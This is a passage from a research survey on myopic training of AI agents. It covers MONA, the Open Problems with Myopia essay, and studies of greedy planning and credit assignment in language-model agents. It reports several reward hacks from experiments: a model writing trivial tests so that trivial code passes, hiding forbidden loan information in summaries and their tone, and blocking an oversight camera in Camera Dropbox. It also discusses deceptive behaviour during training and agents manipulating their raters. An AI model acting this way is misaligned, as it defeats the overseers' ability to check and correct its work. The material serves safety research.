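*Open Problems with Myopia* uses a test case in which an agent can press a button to gain a reward of 1 in the present episode, or run of the task, but lose 10 in the next. A far-sighted agent leaves the button alone, while a time-limited myopic agent should press it. Leaving it alone stands for deception, in which an agent behaves well during training to get something it wants later. The designer therefore wants an agent that reliably presses the button. The essay describes four ways an agent that cares only about the present might still refuse to press, or do something similar.

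One is superrationality, choosing on the assumption that similar reasoners will choose the same way. If the agent presses, it can infer that its predecessor in the last episode pressed too, so its total for this episode is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, and its total is 0. Refraining therefore looks better by 9, even though the agent counts only the present episode. An agent that considers only what its own action causes would still press, because its predecessor's choice is already settled and pressing adds 1 either way.

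The agent may also be uncertain about when it is acting. Suppose pressing the button lowers the reward of every agent acting after step 1,000 by 10, and the agent assigns probability p to being one of them. Its expected reward from pressing is 1 − 10p, so it refrains once p exceeds 0.1. An agent that cannot tell whether it is in training or in real use could have a similar reason to deceive.

Uncertainty about identity can have the same effect. Suppose two players each get 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. If the game has a 50% chance of swapping their actions, each player expects 0.5 whenever exactly one chooses to defect. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, even for a player with no concern for the future.

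The third case, counterfactual mugging, has two buttons. One ends the task and gives the agent a reward of 1. The other gives it a reward of −1 but gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. The present agent might suspect that it is a simulation, which its past self is running to decide whether to let it exist. It might then press the second button to improve its chances of existing.

Finally, myopia does not determine what an agent wants at the present step. A myopic agent could have the goal of not pressing the button. Any sequence of actions fits some short-sighted goal, so myopia alone can never prove that an agent is safe. According to the essay, the most worrying such goal, doing well under the training process itself, is unlikely to arise in practice.

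As a remedy, it suggests giving agents a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, under which they would always defect against copies of themselves and never be uncertain about which agent they are or what time it is. Causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only the effects of its own action, meets most of these requirements. But an agent using it might have reason to rewrite itself, because other theories lead to better outcomes in some of these problems.

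All these cases assume an agent that already reasons about its own situation in a sophisticated way, and the essay reports no experiments. The cases are good reasons not to treat γ = 0 as a guarantee, but they do not show how often a trained agent would reason like this.

### Replacing later rewards with approval

A purely short-sighted agent is also of little use for tasks that need preparation. In the original door example, it takes A for a reward of 1 and never reaches the reward of 2 behind B. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to try to keep the short-sighted training while getting foresight from another source.

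MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers do not want. In the multi-step kind, the high return requires at least two steps.

Ordinary training looks for the action that maximises the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows:

r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

One-step training drops the second term, leaving only

r(s, a)

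MONA then adds a different second term:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the non-myopic approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer can be a person, a program or another model. It gives its estimate when the agent acts, so the agent is still trained only one step ahead. The overseer must predict the action's consequences rather than wait to observe them.

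Approval of this kind can make the agent better than the person it learns from. Suppose an expert takes A half the time and, after taking B, opens the better door 80% of the time. With γ = 1, the expert's average reward after taking B is 1.6, so an overseer who predicts what the expert would do gives B an approval of 1.6. An agent that imitates the expert gets an average reward of 1.3. A MONA agent always takes B, because 1.6 is more than 1, and then always opens the better door, because that gives an immediate reward of 2. Its total reward is 2. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent always does at least as well as the expert whose values supply the approval.

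MONA provably finds the best policy if the approval equals the value of the next state under that policy. This is the exchange between horizon and reward that Pitis described.

The result concerns competence, not safety. If the original reward is flawed, the policy that maximises it may be unwanted, and approval that exactly matched that policy's value would teach the agent to follow it. Daniel Filan made this point in a 2025 podcast interview with MONA co-author David Lindner, saying that such approval would amount to ordinary reinforcement learning. MONA prevents an unwanted strategy only if the overseer either fails to foresee the strategy's payoff or foresees how the agent would get it and disapproves.

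### Which future states an agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference between the two kinds of training as a theorem about causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each action, state or reward to whatever it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive on something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward included in its objective.

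In ordinary training, an action affects the next state, which affects the state after that, and so on to the end of the task. Each state affects a reward, and the objective includes all of these rewards. The agent therefore has a control incentive on every later state and reward.

In MONA, the arrows between states are the same, but the objective for each action counts only the immediate reward and the approval for that action. The agent has a control incentive on both of these and on the state that its action directly produces. Later states affect only later rewards, which this objective leaves out, so the agent has no control incentive on those states. Knowing that covering a camera now would let it collect more reward ten steps later does not make covering the camera a better choice under this objective.

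The theorem does not remove the agent's incentive to influence its own approval, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. *Open Problems with Myopia* discusses withholding some information from the rater, and adapts an example from the researcher Richard Ngo to show the drawback. If an agent plans to write a novel full of propaganda, a rater who reads it may be persuaded by it and approve, but a rater who does not read it is less able to predict its effects. If raters with less information disapprove whenever they are unsure, the agent can do only things whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain.

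The theorem also doesn't rule out a multi-step hack that the agent begins by accident, since an action with high immediate reward may happen to set up a hack that the agent can later carry out. A longer horizon doesn't always bring better results either. In a small counterexample, Farquhar and colleagues describe two paths with total returns of 91 and −91. As Lindner recalled it, the good path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the bad one gives −1, 10 and −100. A one-step agent takes the good path because 1 is more than −1. A two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and takes the bad one, and a three-step agent takes the good path again. As in the hazard fork, the one-step agent chooses the better path only by luck.

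### Writing tests and then code

The experimenters first tested MONA on an agent that helps decide how its own work is marked. The agent was Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each task had two steps. The agent first read a programming problem and wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the correct output. It then wrote a program to solve the problem.

A fixed copy of the same model marked each test. A test scored 1 if its input was valid and its output correct, 0.3 if only one was true, and 0 otherwise. The marking instructions left out how well the tests covered the problem. The program then scored the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The test scores counted a tenth as much as the program's score.

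The experimenters trained on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. The model could already solve such problems, so they told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They ran ordinary training and MONA with ten random seeds each. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training used the reward for the program to train how the model wrote the tests.

To see why this matters, suppose that varied tests score 0.9 and ten copies of one trivial test score 0.8. The agent's program passes 80% of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones. Leaving out the length penalty, the two strategies earn:

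| | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied tests | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Trivial tests | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary training reinforces the trivial tests because they lead to a higher total reward. MONA trains the first step only on that step's reward, so it reinforces the varied tests. It then trains the agent to write a program that passes whatever tests the agent has.

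The agents behaved much like this. After 300 to 400 training steps, both methods had produced better programs. But on a problem about capitalising words, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole phrases. By about 500 steps the ordinary agent was cheating openly. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then a program that returned the list unchanged, whereas the MONA agent sorted the list. Later the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same answer.

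The ordinary agents ended with higher measured reward. The MONA agents did better on separate tests that the agents had not written, even though they had not received more accurate rewards.

Filan asked why the MONA agent did not also write trivial tests. They are correct, so they should earn full marks in the first step, and they take less effort. Lindner answered that if marks depended only on correctness, training would neither encourage nor discourage trivial tests, and the model would initially tend to write more varied ones. He also suspected that the marking model gave slightly higher marks to fuller tests, although it was not instructed to. The experimenters did not try a marker that assessed only correctness.

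The comparison still shows that the longer horizon caused the cheating, because both methods used the same marker. But MONA only removed the incentive that the longer horizon gave the model to write trivial tests. To produce good tests, the model also had to tend to write them, or the marker had to score them higher. A marker that scored short tests higher could have led to trivial ones under MONA too.

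In another two-step experiment, an agent summarised a loan application and then made a decision on it. Ordinary training taught the agent to hide information in the summary that it was not supposed to use, and then to use it in the decision, while MONA did not. An auction experiment gave no clear result. The experimenters expected ordinary training to teach two bidding agents to collude, but the agents tried it and then went back to competing, as they did under MONA. Ordinary training therefore does not always find a profitable multi-step strategy when one exists.

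### Camera Dropbox

The language-model tasks were only two steps long. To study longer strategies, the experimenters used Camera Dropbox, a gridworld based on a 2015 proposal by Stuart Armstrong. The agent moves around a four-by-four grid that contains two boxes and has a hole in the bottom left corner. The designers want it to push one box into the hole. A camera pointed along the bottom row ends the episode when it detects a box going in.

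The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box that enters the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. It can push a box in front of the camera to keep the episode going after the first box goes in, and then push in the second box too.

Suppose the intended route, which pushes in one box, takes 8 steps. The unwanted strategy pushes in two boxes and takes 22 steps, with the first box entering the hole at step 14. The intended route returns 1 − 0.08 = 0.92, and the unwanted strategy returns 2 − 0.22 = 1.78. The step penalty cannot change this order because an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so pushing in two boxes always earns at least 1.5, while pushing in one always earns less than 1.

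What an agent without approval prefers at the start depends on how many steps of reward it counts:

| Steps counted | One box | Two boxes | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 | neither |
| 8 | 0.92 | −0.08 | one box |
| 14 | 0.92 | 0.86 | one box |
| 22 | 0.92 | 1.78 | two boxes |

With a one-step horizon the agent has no guidance, and with a 22-step horizon it blocks the camera. At horizons in between, it does what the designers want, but only because the reward for the second box comes after the horizon ends.

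A fixed cut-off like this is stricter than a low discount factor. With these step counts, an agent with γ = 0.9 also pushes in only one box. But if the reward for the second box were 10 instead of 1, its discounted value would be large enough to make that agent block the camera, while an agent that counted only 14 steps would still ignore that reward.

The experimenters calculated approval as the expected future reward of a policy that pushes in exactly one box. In the example, this policy starts 8 steps from finishing. A step that leaves it 7 steps away has an approval of 0.93, or 0.92 after the step penalty. If a push towards the camera's line of sight leaves it 9 steps away, the total after the penalty is 0.90. The one-step agent therefore heads for the hole without counting any reward beyond its next move. The overseer's policy never exploits a blocked camera, so the approval includes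 no reward for blocking it.

With exact approval, the one-step agent reliably pushed in a single box. As the experimenters lengthened the horizon, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where doing so took fewer steps and eventually from most positions.

They then added random noise to the approval to imitate a less reliable overseer. With a lot of noise, the one-step agent often failed the task, because the differences in approval between neighbouring moves are small. Counting more steps helped because the agent could then take the real reward for the box into account. Even with considerable noise, some horizons were long enough for the agent to succeed but too short for it to find the trick. Lindner gave roughly 5 to 15 steps as an example. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided the trick better than with very noisy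 approval.

Larger grids gave similar results. In another version, the agent had to use one, two or three semi-transparent boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it cheated. A designer could use this to choose a horizon only if they knew how many steps the shortest harmful strategy takes, and MONA is intended for situations where they don't.

Those experiments calculated values exactly. The experimenters also trained neural networks with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Again, ordinary training led to camera-blocking, while MONA led to the intended behaviour. In one test, they applied MONA to a network that always blocked the camera. The network stopped doing so in about as many training steps as MONA needed to teach the task from scratch. Since this network already knew the trick, MONA does more than make an agent less likely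 to discover it.

However, random noise is a mild kind of error. Filan pointed out that people's mistakes usually have a pattern. Lindner agreed that a systematic bias could be more harmful if it favoured actions that prepare for a hack, though he did not expect such biases to be common.

### When approval depends on what actually happens

An overseer could try to improve its forecasts by letting the task run to the end and seeing how well it goes. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan experiment. After the agent wrote each summary, a frozen model made the decision, and the experimenters used the result as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to pass on hidden information, using the tone of the summary, and the frozen model responded to that tone.

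Training still optimised only the reward for a single step, but that reward now included the final outcome. The agent was therefore rewarded for anything that improved the outcome, including a hidden signal that no overseer had noticed. It could learn how the frozen model would react and write for that model, so it didn't need to cooperate with its own later self.

Farquhar and colleagues list six sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

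| Source of approval | Limitation |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how well they could finish the task themselves | The agent learns only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer has to understand why the action helps |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | It may foresee the reward from a hack without reporting the hack |
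| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | This is close to ordinary training |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | This is the same as ordinary training |

The main language-model experiments used approval of the second type. A person can often recognise a good plan without being able to devise it, so this type leaves the agent more freedom than the first.

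Forecasts can also lead an overseer to approve a hack without anyone observing the outcome. Filan observed that an overseer who foresees neither the hack nor its payoff gives it no extra approval, and one who foresees both disapproves. The danger comes from an overseer who correctly predicts a high reward but not how the agent will get it. For example, an overseer might rightly expect a company set up by the agent to be profitable, without realising that the profits will come from misconduct. Lindner thought this combination unlikely when a person imagines the steps in detail, but agreed that a prediction market could fail in this way. Approval therefore needs to come from someone who can follow the steps that lead to the reward, not just predict the reward accurately.

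### A partial reproduction with learned approval

In Camera Dropbox, the experimenters obtained ideal approval by solving the task themselves. Designers of a useful system would probably have to train a model to supply that approval. Heath (2026) took a first step toward this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, starting from the code and results DeepMind released.

| | Camera-blocking | Intended behaviour |
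|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best calibrated learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows come from DeepMind's released result files, which agree with the published claim. Heath did not repeat the full neural-network training, but he did rerun the version that calculates values exactly.

The bottom row comes from his own training. He trained two simple classifiers, one to predict the probability of the intended behaviour and one to predict that of camera-blocking, and used the difference between the two probabilities as approval. In the best run the agent never blocked the camera, but it usually failed to push a box into the hole.

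This run lasted 1,536 steps, and Heath's others lasted between 768 and 3,072, compared with about a million in the original. Episodes last up to 50 steps, so this run may have had as few as 31 of them. An agent that has barely learned to move boxes is unlikely to discover a trick that needs several pushes in the right order. Heath acknowledges that the agent may have avoided hacking because it learned so little, and that longer training could produce either competence or hacking. Heath also ran most settings with only one random seed.

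The design is also limited because one of the classifiers learns to recognise camera-blocking, which requires somebody to know already what the hack looks like. MONA's main attraction is that it should work when nobody knows this. The pilot is therefore weak evidence about learned approval, and the evidence for MONA in Camera Dropbox still comes almost entirely from the original experiments.

### What short-sighted training gives up

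Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. A chatbot, for example, can flatter users for a better rating in one response. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that listed the expected answer to each test, and sometimes did. The penalty on long programs discouraged this, but it was not part of MONA.

How much this matters depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a single reply, the overseer has to judge a few paragraphs, but if it is a day's work, the agent has time to carry out a whole scheme within it. Lindner suggests choosing the longest step in which the agent could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people could not undo. He adds that developers who train chatbots on ratings of single responses are already doing something close to MONA. Choosing a good step is harder for agents that work for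 hours, because it requires knowing what the agent could do in that time.

The other main drawback is that the agent cannot learn good strategies whose value the overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained on their approval would probably not have learned it.

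Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that this is a good example. He says Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, so a panel of top players might have approved it. He thinks some of the opening moves that programs discovered are better examples, because people understood them only after following the play for about ten moves. He proposes training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass its overseer. Lindner expects that such a program could become much better than people, because judging a move is easier than inventing it, but would still miss some exceptional moves.

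The existing experiments cannot show how large this loss would be. In all three, the extra reward from ordinary training came from behaviour the designers did not want, so giving it up sacrificed nothing of value. A fair test would need a task where a long horizon leads to both useful discoveries and hidden hacks.

MONA relies on the overseer's judgement, rather than the agent's experience, to value later options. If the overseer does not realise that an action permanently removes an option, the agent receives no signal about the loss, even if it would have learned from experience that the option was valuable. MONA also does not protect a vase that both the reward and the overseer ignore, because breaking it takes only one step. MONA could be combined with a penalty for lost options, but the two address different problems.

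Because of these drawbacks, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They expected that designers could detect and correct most reward hacking in those systems. They proposed it for later systems whose strategies people cannot follow, and for cases where even a low rate of hidden failure would be unacceptable. They also pointed out that MONA only removes an incentive, and that a model may still pursue far-sighted aims it acquired in some other way. Lindner said in 2025 that the team had hoped for a more realistic demonstration but had not managed one, partly because language-model agents were then too weak to explore sensible strategies over many steps.

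## The view that language-model agents look ahead too little

Training an agent to ignore later steps makes sense only if it would otherwise plan too far ahead, and some researchers think that current language-model agents don't plan far enough ahead. These agents are language models that work in a loop, reading a description of their situation, writing an action, reading what happened and writing the next action. They may also write out their reasoning before acting, which is called chain of thought.

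Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that an agent that reasons step by step is not planning, because it rates each available action by how good it looks now and takes the highest-rated one. They call this a step-wise greedy policy. In the original door example, a greedy agent takes A because its rating of B leaves out the reward of 2 behind the door. Better reasoning about each step would not change that choice.

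### Searching a graph of facts

Wang and colleagues tested the claim on questions that an agent answers by moving through a knowledge graph, a network in which labelled links connect people, places and things. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, the agent starts at the film, follows a link to the director and then another to the birthplace. The experimenters removed most other causes of failure by giving each move one certain result, showing the agent which moves were available, and ensuring that its part of the graph always contained a route to the answer.

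The experiment used one small language model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, and changed only the rule for choosing a move. The single-step rule chose the move with the highest immediate score. Beam search kept the eight partial routes with the highest total scores so far. The look-ahead rule followed each possible move with one more and compared the combined scores of the two moves.

Accuracy fell as questions required longer routes, quickly under the single-step rule and beam search and more slowly with look-ahead. Even the longer routes were fairly short, typically two to four links in the harder question set and one or two in the easier one.

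The experimenters then examined the agent's first move. They counted a move as a "myopic trap" if it had one of the highest immediate scores but led somewhere much worse than another available move did, for example to a region with no route to the answer. They also recorded when the agent first left every best route, and how often it still reached the answer afterwards. The averages over three question sets include FLARE, the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose:

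| | Single step | Beam search | Look-ahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Beam search considers more routes than the single-step rule, but it took traps more often because it ranks those routes by adding up the same misleading scores.

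In a further test, the experimenters chose the first move themselves. All the rules performed about equally well after a correct first move, and all failed after a move into a trap. Wang and colleagues conclude that early short-sighted commitments cause most of the failures on longer routes. The failures after a trap are weak evidence for this, since no rule can reach the answer from a region that has no route to it. The similar performance after a correct move is more informative, because it shows that on these graphs the rules differed mainly in their choice of first move.

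### The three propositions

Wang and colleagues also prove three propositions, which can be explained with two actions, A and B. Suppose an agent has a fixed score for each action and scores A higher than B. Neither action gives an immediate reward, but the agent later receives 0 after A and M after B. The agent takes A and gets nothing, however large M is, because its scores do not depend on M. The first proposition is that for any such scores, there is an environment where the agent's loss is arbitrarily large.

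The second proposition extends this to beam search. If the search keeps eight partial routes, the proof adds nine worthless actions with a score of 1 and gives the good action a score of 0. The search discards the good action at the first step and cannot get it back. The same proof works for a wider search if more worthless actions are added.

The third is that a little look-ahead is enough in such cases. An agent that counts both the immediate reward and the reward after the next action takes M into account and chooses B.

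A fixed amount of look-ahead has its own blind spot, as Wang and colleagues show in an appendix. If an agent counts only the next k rewards, a designer can place every reward at step k + 1. In a task of H steps, the agent can then lose at least

R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where R is the largest single reward and the brackets mean rounding down. With k = 3 and 41 steps, the loss is 10R. In Camera Dropbox the same kind of cut-off was useful, because the reward beyond it came from blocking the camera.

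The propositions are correct, but they concern policies that are greedy by definition. The proof fixes the scores first and then constructs an environment in which they lead to the wrong choice. Accurate action values avoid this problem because they change with M. The agent in the door example that has stored 1 for A and 1.8 for B also takes the action with the highest number, but it chooses far-sightedly because its numbers include later reward. A language model reads a description of its environment, so its rating of B could take M into account if the description mentions M. Whether it does is an empirical question that the propositions cannot settle.

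### FLARE

FLARE (Future-aware LookAhead with Reward Estimation) makes the agent simulate the consequences of possible moves before choosing one. Wang and colleagues built it on Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs such as AlphaGo also use. Before each move, FLARE runs 16 simulations, each up to three moves deep. A language model proposes at most eight moves at each point. It also rates the simulated routes by comparing whole routes with one another instead of scoring single moves. A move's value, Q, is the average rating of the simulated routes that include it.

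To decide which move to simulate next, FLARE picks the one with the highest

Q(s, a) + 1.4 √( ln N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1) )

N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through state s, and N(s, a) is the number that took move a there. The second term favours moves that FLARE has rarely tried. Suppose it has tried one move nine times, with an average of 0.6, and another three times, with an average of 0.5. The totals are about 1.30 and 1.60, so it simulates the second move next. When the simulations end, it makes the move with the highest Q, discards the rest of the plan and starts again from the new state.

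The main comparison used four language models in two existing agent frameworks. Average accuracy was:

| Rule for choosing | ComplexWebQuestions | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% |
| Look-ahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% |

LLaMA 3.1 8B with FLARE beat the much stronger GPT-4o with the single-step rule in five of six comparisons, and was 0.1 points behind in the sixth. The extra simulation requires more computation. In one of the frameworks, FLARE with the 8B model averaged about 21,000 tokens (word fragments). Without the limit on which moves to consider, it needed about 61,000 to reach similar accuracy.

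### Whether reasoning models choose greedily

These experiments show that look-ahead helps an agent whose rule for choosing is greedy. They are weaker evidence that reasoning is greedy, because the experimenters wrote the single-step rule as a formula that picks the highest immediate score. A trap is defined as a move with a high immediate score and poor prospects, so the trap rate of 55.6% largely measures how often the move with the highest immediate score has poor prospects on these graphs. A model that reasons freely could look ahead in words, for example by writing that A ends the task while B leads to a door worth 2, and then choosing B. The absence of a visible search also does not prove that a model is greedy, since game-playing networks can look ahead within their internal activity.

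The diagnosis is also limited because it used an 8B model, although a larger model still had the problem. In one framework, FLARE raised accuracy on ComplexWebQuestions by 11.2 points for LLaMA 3.1 8B and by 15.4 points for GPT-4o. But none of the four models in this comparison was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, as some later models have been.

Wang and colleagues included one such policy in a test on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent completes chores by typing commands. The success rate was 61.3% for an agent that reasoned and acted in the ordinary way, 77.8% for one that used FLARE, and 77.4% for a policy trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting. The test had 200 tasks, so the last two results differ by less than one task. Wang and colleagues argue that the trained policy looks ahead to some extent because training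 can build planning into a model's parameters. That interpretation is reasonable, but it implies that a model can plan without an external search.

Language models can also write usable plans. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes a study of agents that use software tools to work with data. Agents that wrote a complete plan and revised it only when necessary were as accurate as agents that reasoned afresh before every action, and they used a third to a half as many tokens. A model that could judge only the next step would not have managed this. However, the tasks were well defined, so little could go wrong with the plans.

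### Values that a model holds but does not act on

An agent may also choose badly even when it has the information to choose well. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for this in three language models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. They had noticed that agents often loop, alternating between two actions after seeing that neither helps. Qwen2.5-7B did this on 81% of the maps in a simple navigation task.

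Luo and colleagues used probes to find out what the models represent. A probe is a simple formula that experimenters fit to a network's internal activity to predict some quantity, in this case the relative value of the available actions. If a probe ranks the actions correctly while the model picks a worse one, the information was present in some form but did not determine the choice. Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation.

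The two tasks used different standards for which action was better. In the first, the agent crosses a five-by-five grid and sees only the four cells next to it, but its prompt lists every cell it has seen so far. The better move is the one that leaves the shortest route to the goal on this partial map, counting unseen cells as free. Suppose the goal is two cells to the right and the cell in between is blocked. Going up leaves three steps, while going left leaves five. Counting the rows and columns to the goal without regard to the blocked cell would give three for both, so the experimenters could check whether the probe's ranking reflected obstacles.

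This standard leaves out the value of information. A move that takes an extra step but reveals whether a passage is open counts as a mistake, even when it is sensible. The models often went in loops, which suggests that most of their counted mistakes were real, but some may not have been.

The second task was WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase fits a request. Nobody can calculate the best click, so the experimenters took a page with several products, made the agent click on each candidate in turn, and let the same model continue 40 times from each click. They counted the click with the higher average final reward as the better one. An option's value in WebShop therefore depends on how well this model later uses it.

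At each decision, the experimenters compared the model's preferred action with the probe's:

| | Both right | Only the model right | Only the probe right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 1.8% | **58.3%** | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 0.1% | **37.5%** | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 0.2% | **34.2%** | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 8.3% | **43.9%** | 7.4% |
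| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 12.7% | **39.8%** | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 9.5% | **39.8%** | 10.3% |

In the grid, the probe was right in almost every case where the model made a wrong move. In WebShop, the models chose the better product only about half the time, while the probes identified it in 80% to 84% of cases. The WebShop figures probably overstate how badly the models usually choose, because the experimenters kept only pages where the model picked at least two different products across 48 samples, which selects for pages where it was unsure.

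If this account is right, the agents have usable values but choose by a rule that does not follow them. This is the third source of neglect, and it would explain their behaviour more than a lack of look-ahead does.

### Whether the probe does the work

A probe can correctly predict a value that the model never computed. Suppose a network stores the agent's column, 1, and the goal's column, 4, as separate numbers. A linear probe can subtract the first from the second to calculate that the goal is three columns to the right, even if the network never does this subtraction.

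Luo and colleagues have a partial answer. Their probes predicted distances well at cells where a known obstacle forces a detour, far better than counting rows and columns did. This suggests that the network had already partly related the obstacles to the goal. But other probes could reconstruct the known map, with all 25 cells correct in 72% to 80% of cases, so the distance probes may have computed the detours from the map themselves. A stricter comparison would train the same kind of probe directly on the map, without the network, and measure how much worse it did. The evidence from WebShop is less clear, because simply matching words in the request to words in the product description already ranked the products well.

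A second way to answer the question is to change the model's internal activity and see whether its choice changes. Luo and colleagues first pushed the activity in the direction the probe reads. The probe's reading changed as intended, but the model's preferences barely moved when the push was only as large as the probe implied. The quantity the probe reads therefore does not by itself drive the choice.

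They then looked for a better direction by observing how the activity changes when values change. For the grid, they made pairs of prompts that were identical except for one cell, which was blocked in one prompt and free in the other. For each pair they recorded the change in the probe's values, Δv, and the change in internal activity, Δh. They then fitted a matrix B to make

Σ ‖Δh − BΔv‖²

as small as possible, with an added penalty on large entries in B. To favour an action, they calculated the change in values they wanted, multiplied it by B and added the result to the model's activity. They call this Natural Value Transport. In later layers of the network it shifted preferences towards the action that the probe favoured, and did so more consistently than pushes of the same size along the probe's direction or at random.

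Finally, they combined the two. While the agent worked, the probe picked the better action and the edit pushed the model towards it.

| | Episodes | Before | After | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid success, Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 24% |
| Grid success, GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 17% |
| Grid success, Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 37% |
| WebShop reward, Qwen2.5-7B | 671 | 0.473 | 0.501 | 42% |
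| WebShop reward, GPT-OSS-20B | 503 | 0.417 | 0.458 | 17% |
| WebShop reward, Qwen2.5-32B | 454 | 0.358 | 0.452 | 55% |

The largest gain in WebShop, from 0.358 to 0.452, was measured on 454 episodes in which the agent faced at least one choice between several products. Without steering, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 0.293 on all 1,502 tasks. If results on the other tasks stayed the same, the gain would raise that average to only about 0.32. In many of the remaining tasks the agent never buys anything, and allowing it 30 steps instead of 15 hardly helped. In the grid, the controller also replaced moves into walls and known obstacles with the best valid move, which may account for part of the improvement.

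The gains show that the information in the model's activity is good enough to improve its decisions, but the model may not have compared the actions itself. The experimenters trained the probe on correct distances or sampled rewards, so the probe may have completed the calculation, and steering would help just as much if it had.

The study also provides little evidence about models that reason at length. The experimenters read the model's activity before it had written any reasoning. They did not ask the Qwen models to reason, and they ran GPT-OSS-20B at its lowest reasoning setting. Writing out the consequences of each action might be what makes a model use its stored values when it chooses, in which case the gap between those values and its choices would shrink as it reasons.

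### Giving credit to single actions

Another possible cause is that training often doesn't distinguish the actions that affected the outcome from those that didn't. GRPO, a common method for training language models, has the model attempt the same task several times. It then compares each attempt's final reward with the group's average and reinforces or discourages every action in that attempt by the same amount.

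Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, explain why this gets worse as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent that answers questions with a search engine succeeds 50% of the time overall, 90% after a useful search and 10% after a useless one. If it searches well but then writes the wrong answer, the reward is 0. That is below the average of 0.5, so training discourages the good search along with the bad answer. If training instead compared the agent's chance of success before and after each action, it would credit the search with raising that chance from 50% to 90% and blame the answer for the failure.

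Hindsight Policy Optimization estimates an action's value by looking back from successful attempts. If the agent takes an action in 20% of all attempts that reach a state, but in 40% of those that go on to succeed, then success is twice as likely after that action as it is on average from that state. The method doesn't need a separate network to predict the action's value.

The difficulty is that language-model agents rarely repeat an action word for word. "Who is the president?" and "I want to know who the president is" would count as different actions, and each might occur only once. Jiang and colleagues therefore use another model to place each action and its situation at a point in a space where similar meanings are close together. They then look for a scoring function v that makes the difference

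(average of v over successful attempts) − (average of v over all attempts)

as large as possible, under the condition that the scores of two points can never differ by more than the distance between them. Two wordings of the same question then get almost the same score. The method combines these scores with GRPO's usual comparison of whole attempts.

With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on seven sets of search questions rose from 39.5% under GRPO to about 44%, with gains of more than 3 points on most of the sets that required several searches. In TextCraft, a crafting game, the success rate rose from 87% to 93%. A variant that took its successful examples from a fixed collection instead of the current attempts did about as well or better, and it still had examples to learn from when every current attempt failed.

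Actions with similar wording can differ in which later options they rule out. "Delete the copy" and "delete the original" have nearly the same meaning on most measures, but only the second can lose the data permanently. A condition that forces similar actions to have similar scores could blur this difference. Jiang and colleagues accept some of this bias in exchange for more stable training, but tests on search questions and crafting don't show how much it matters in cases like this.

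### Learning from failures that began well

GRPO also learns nothing when every attempt fails, because every reward then equals the average. Zhou and Li (2026) found in *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes* that this affected over 90% of steps early in training on WebShop. About 65% of steps still gave no signal under GiGPO, a later method that also compares what happened after different attempts reached the same state.

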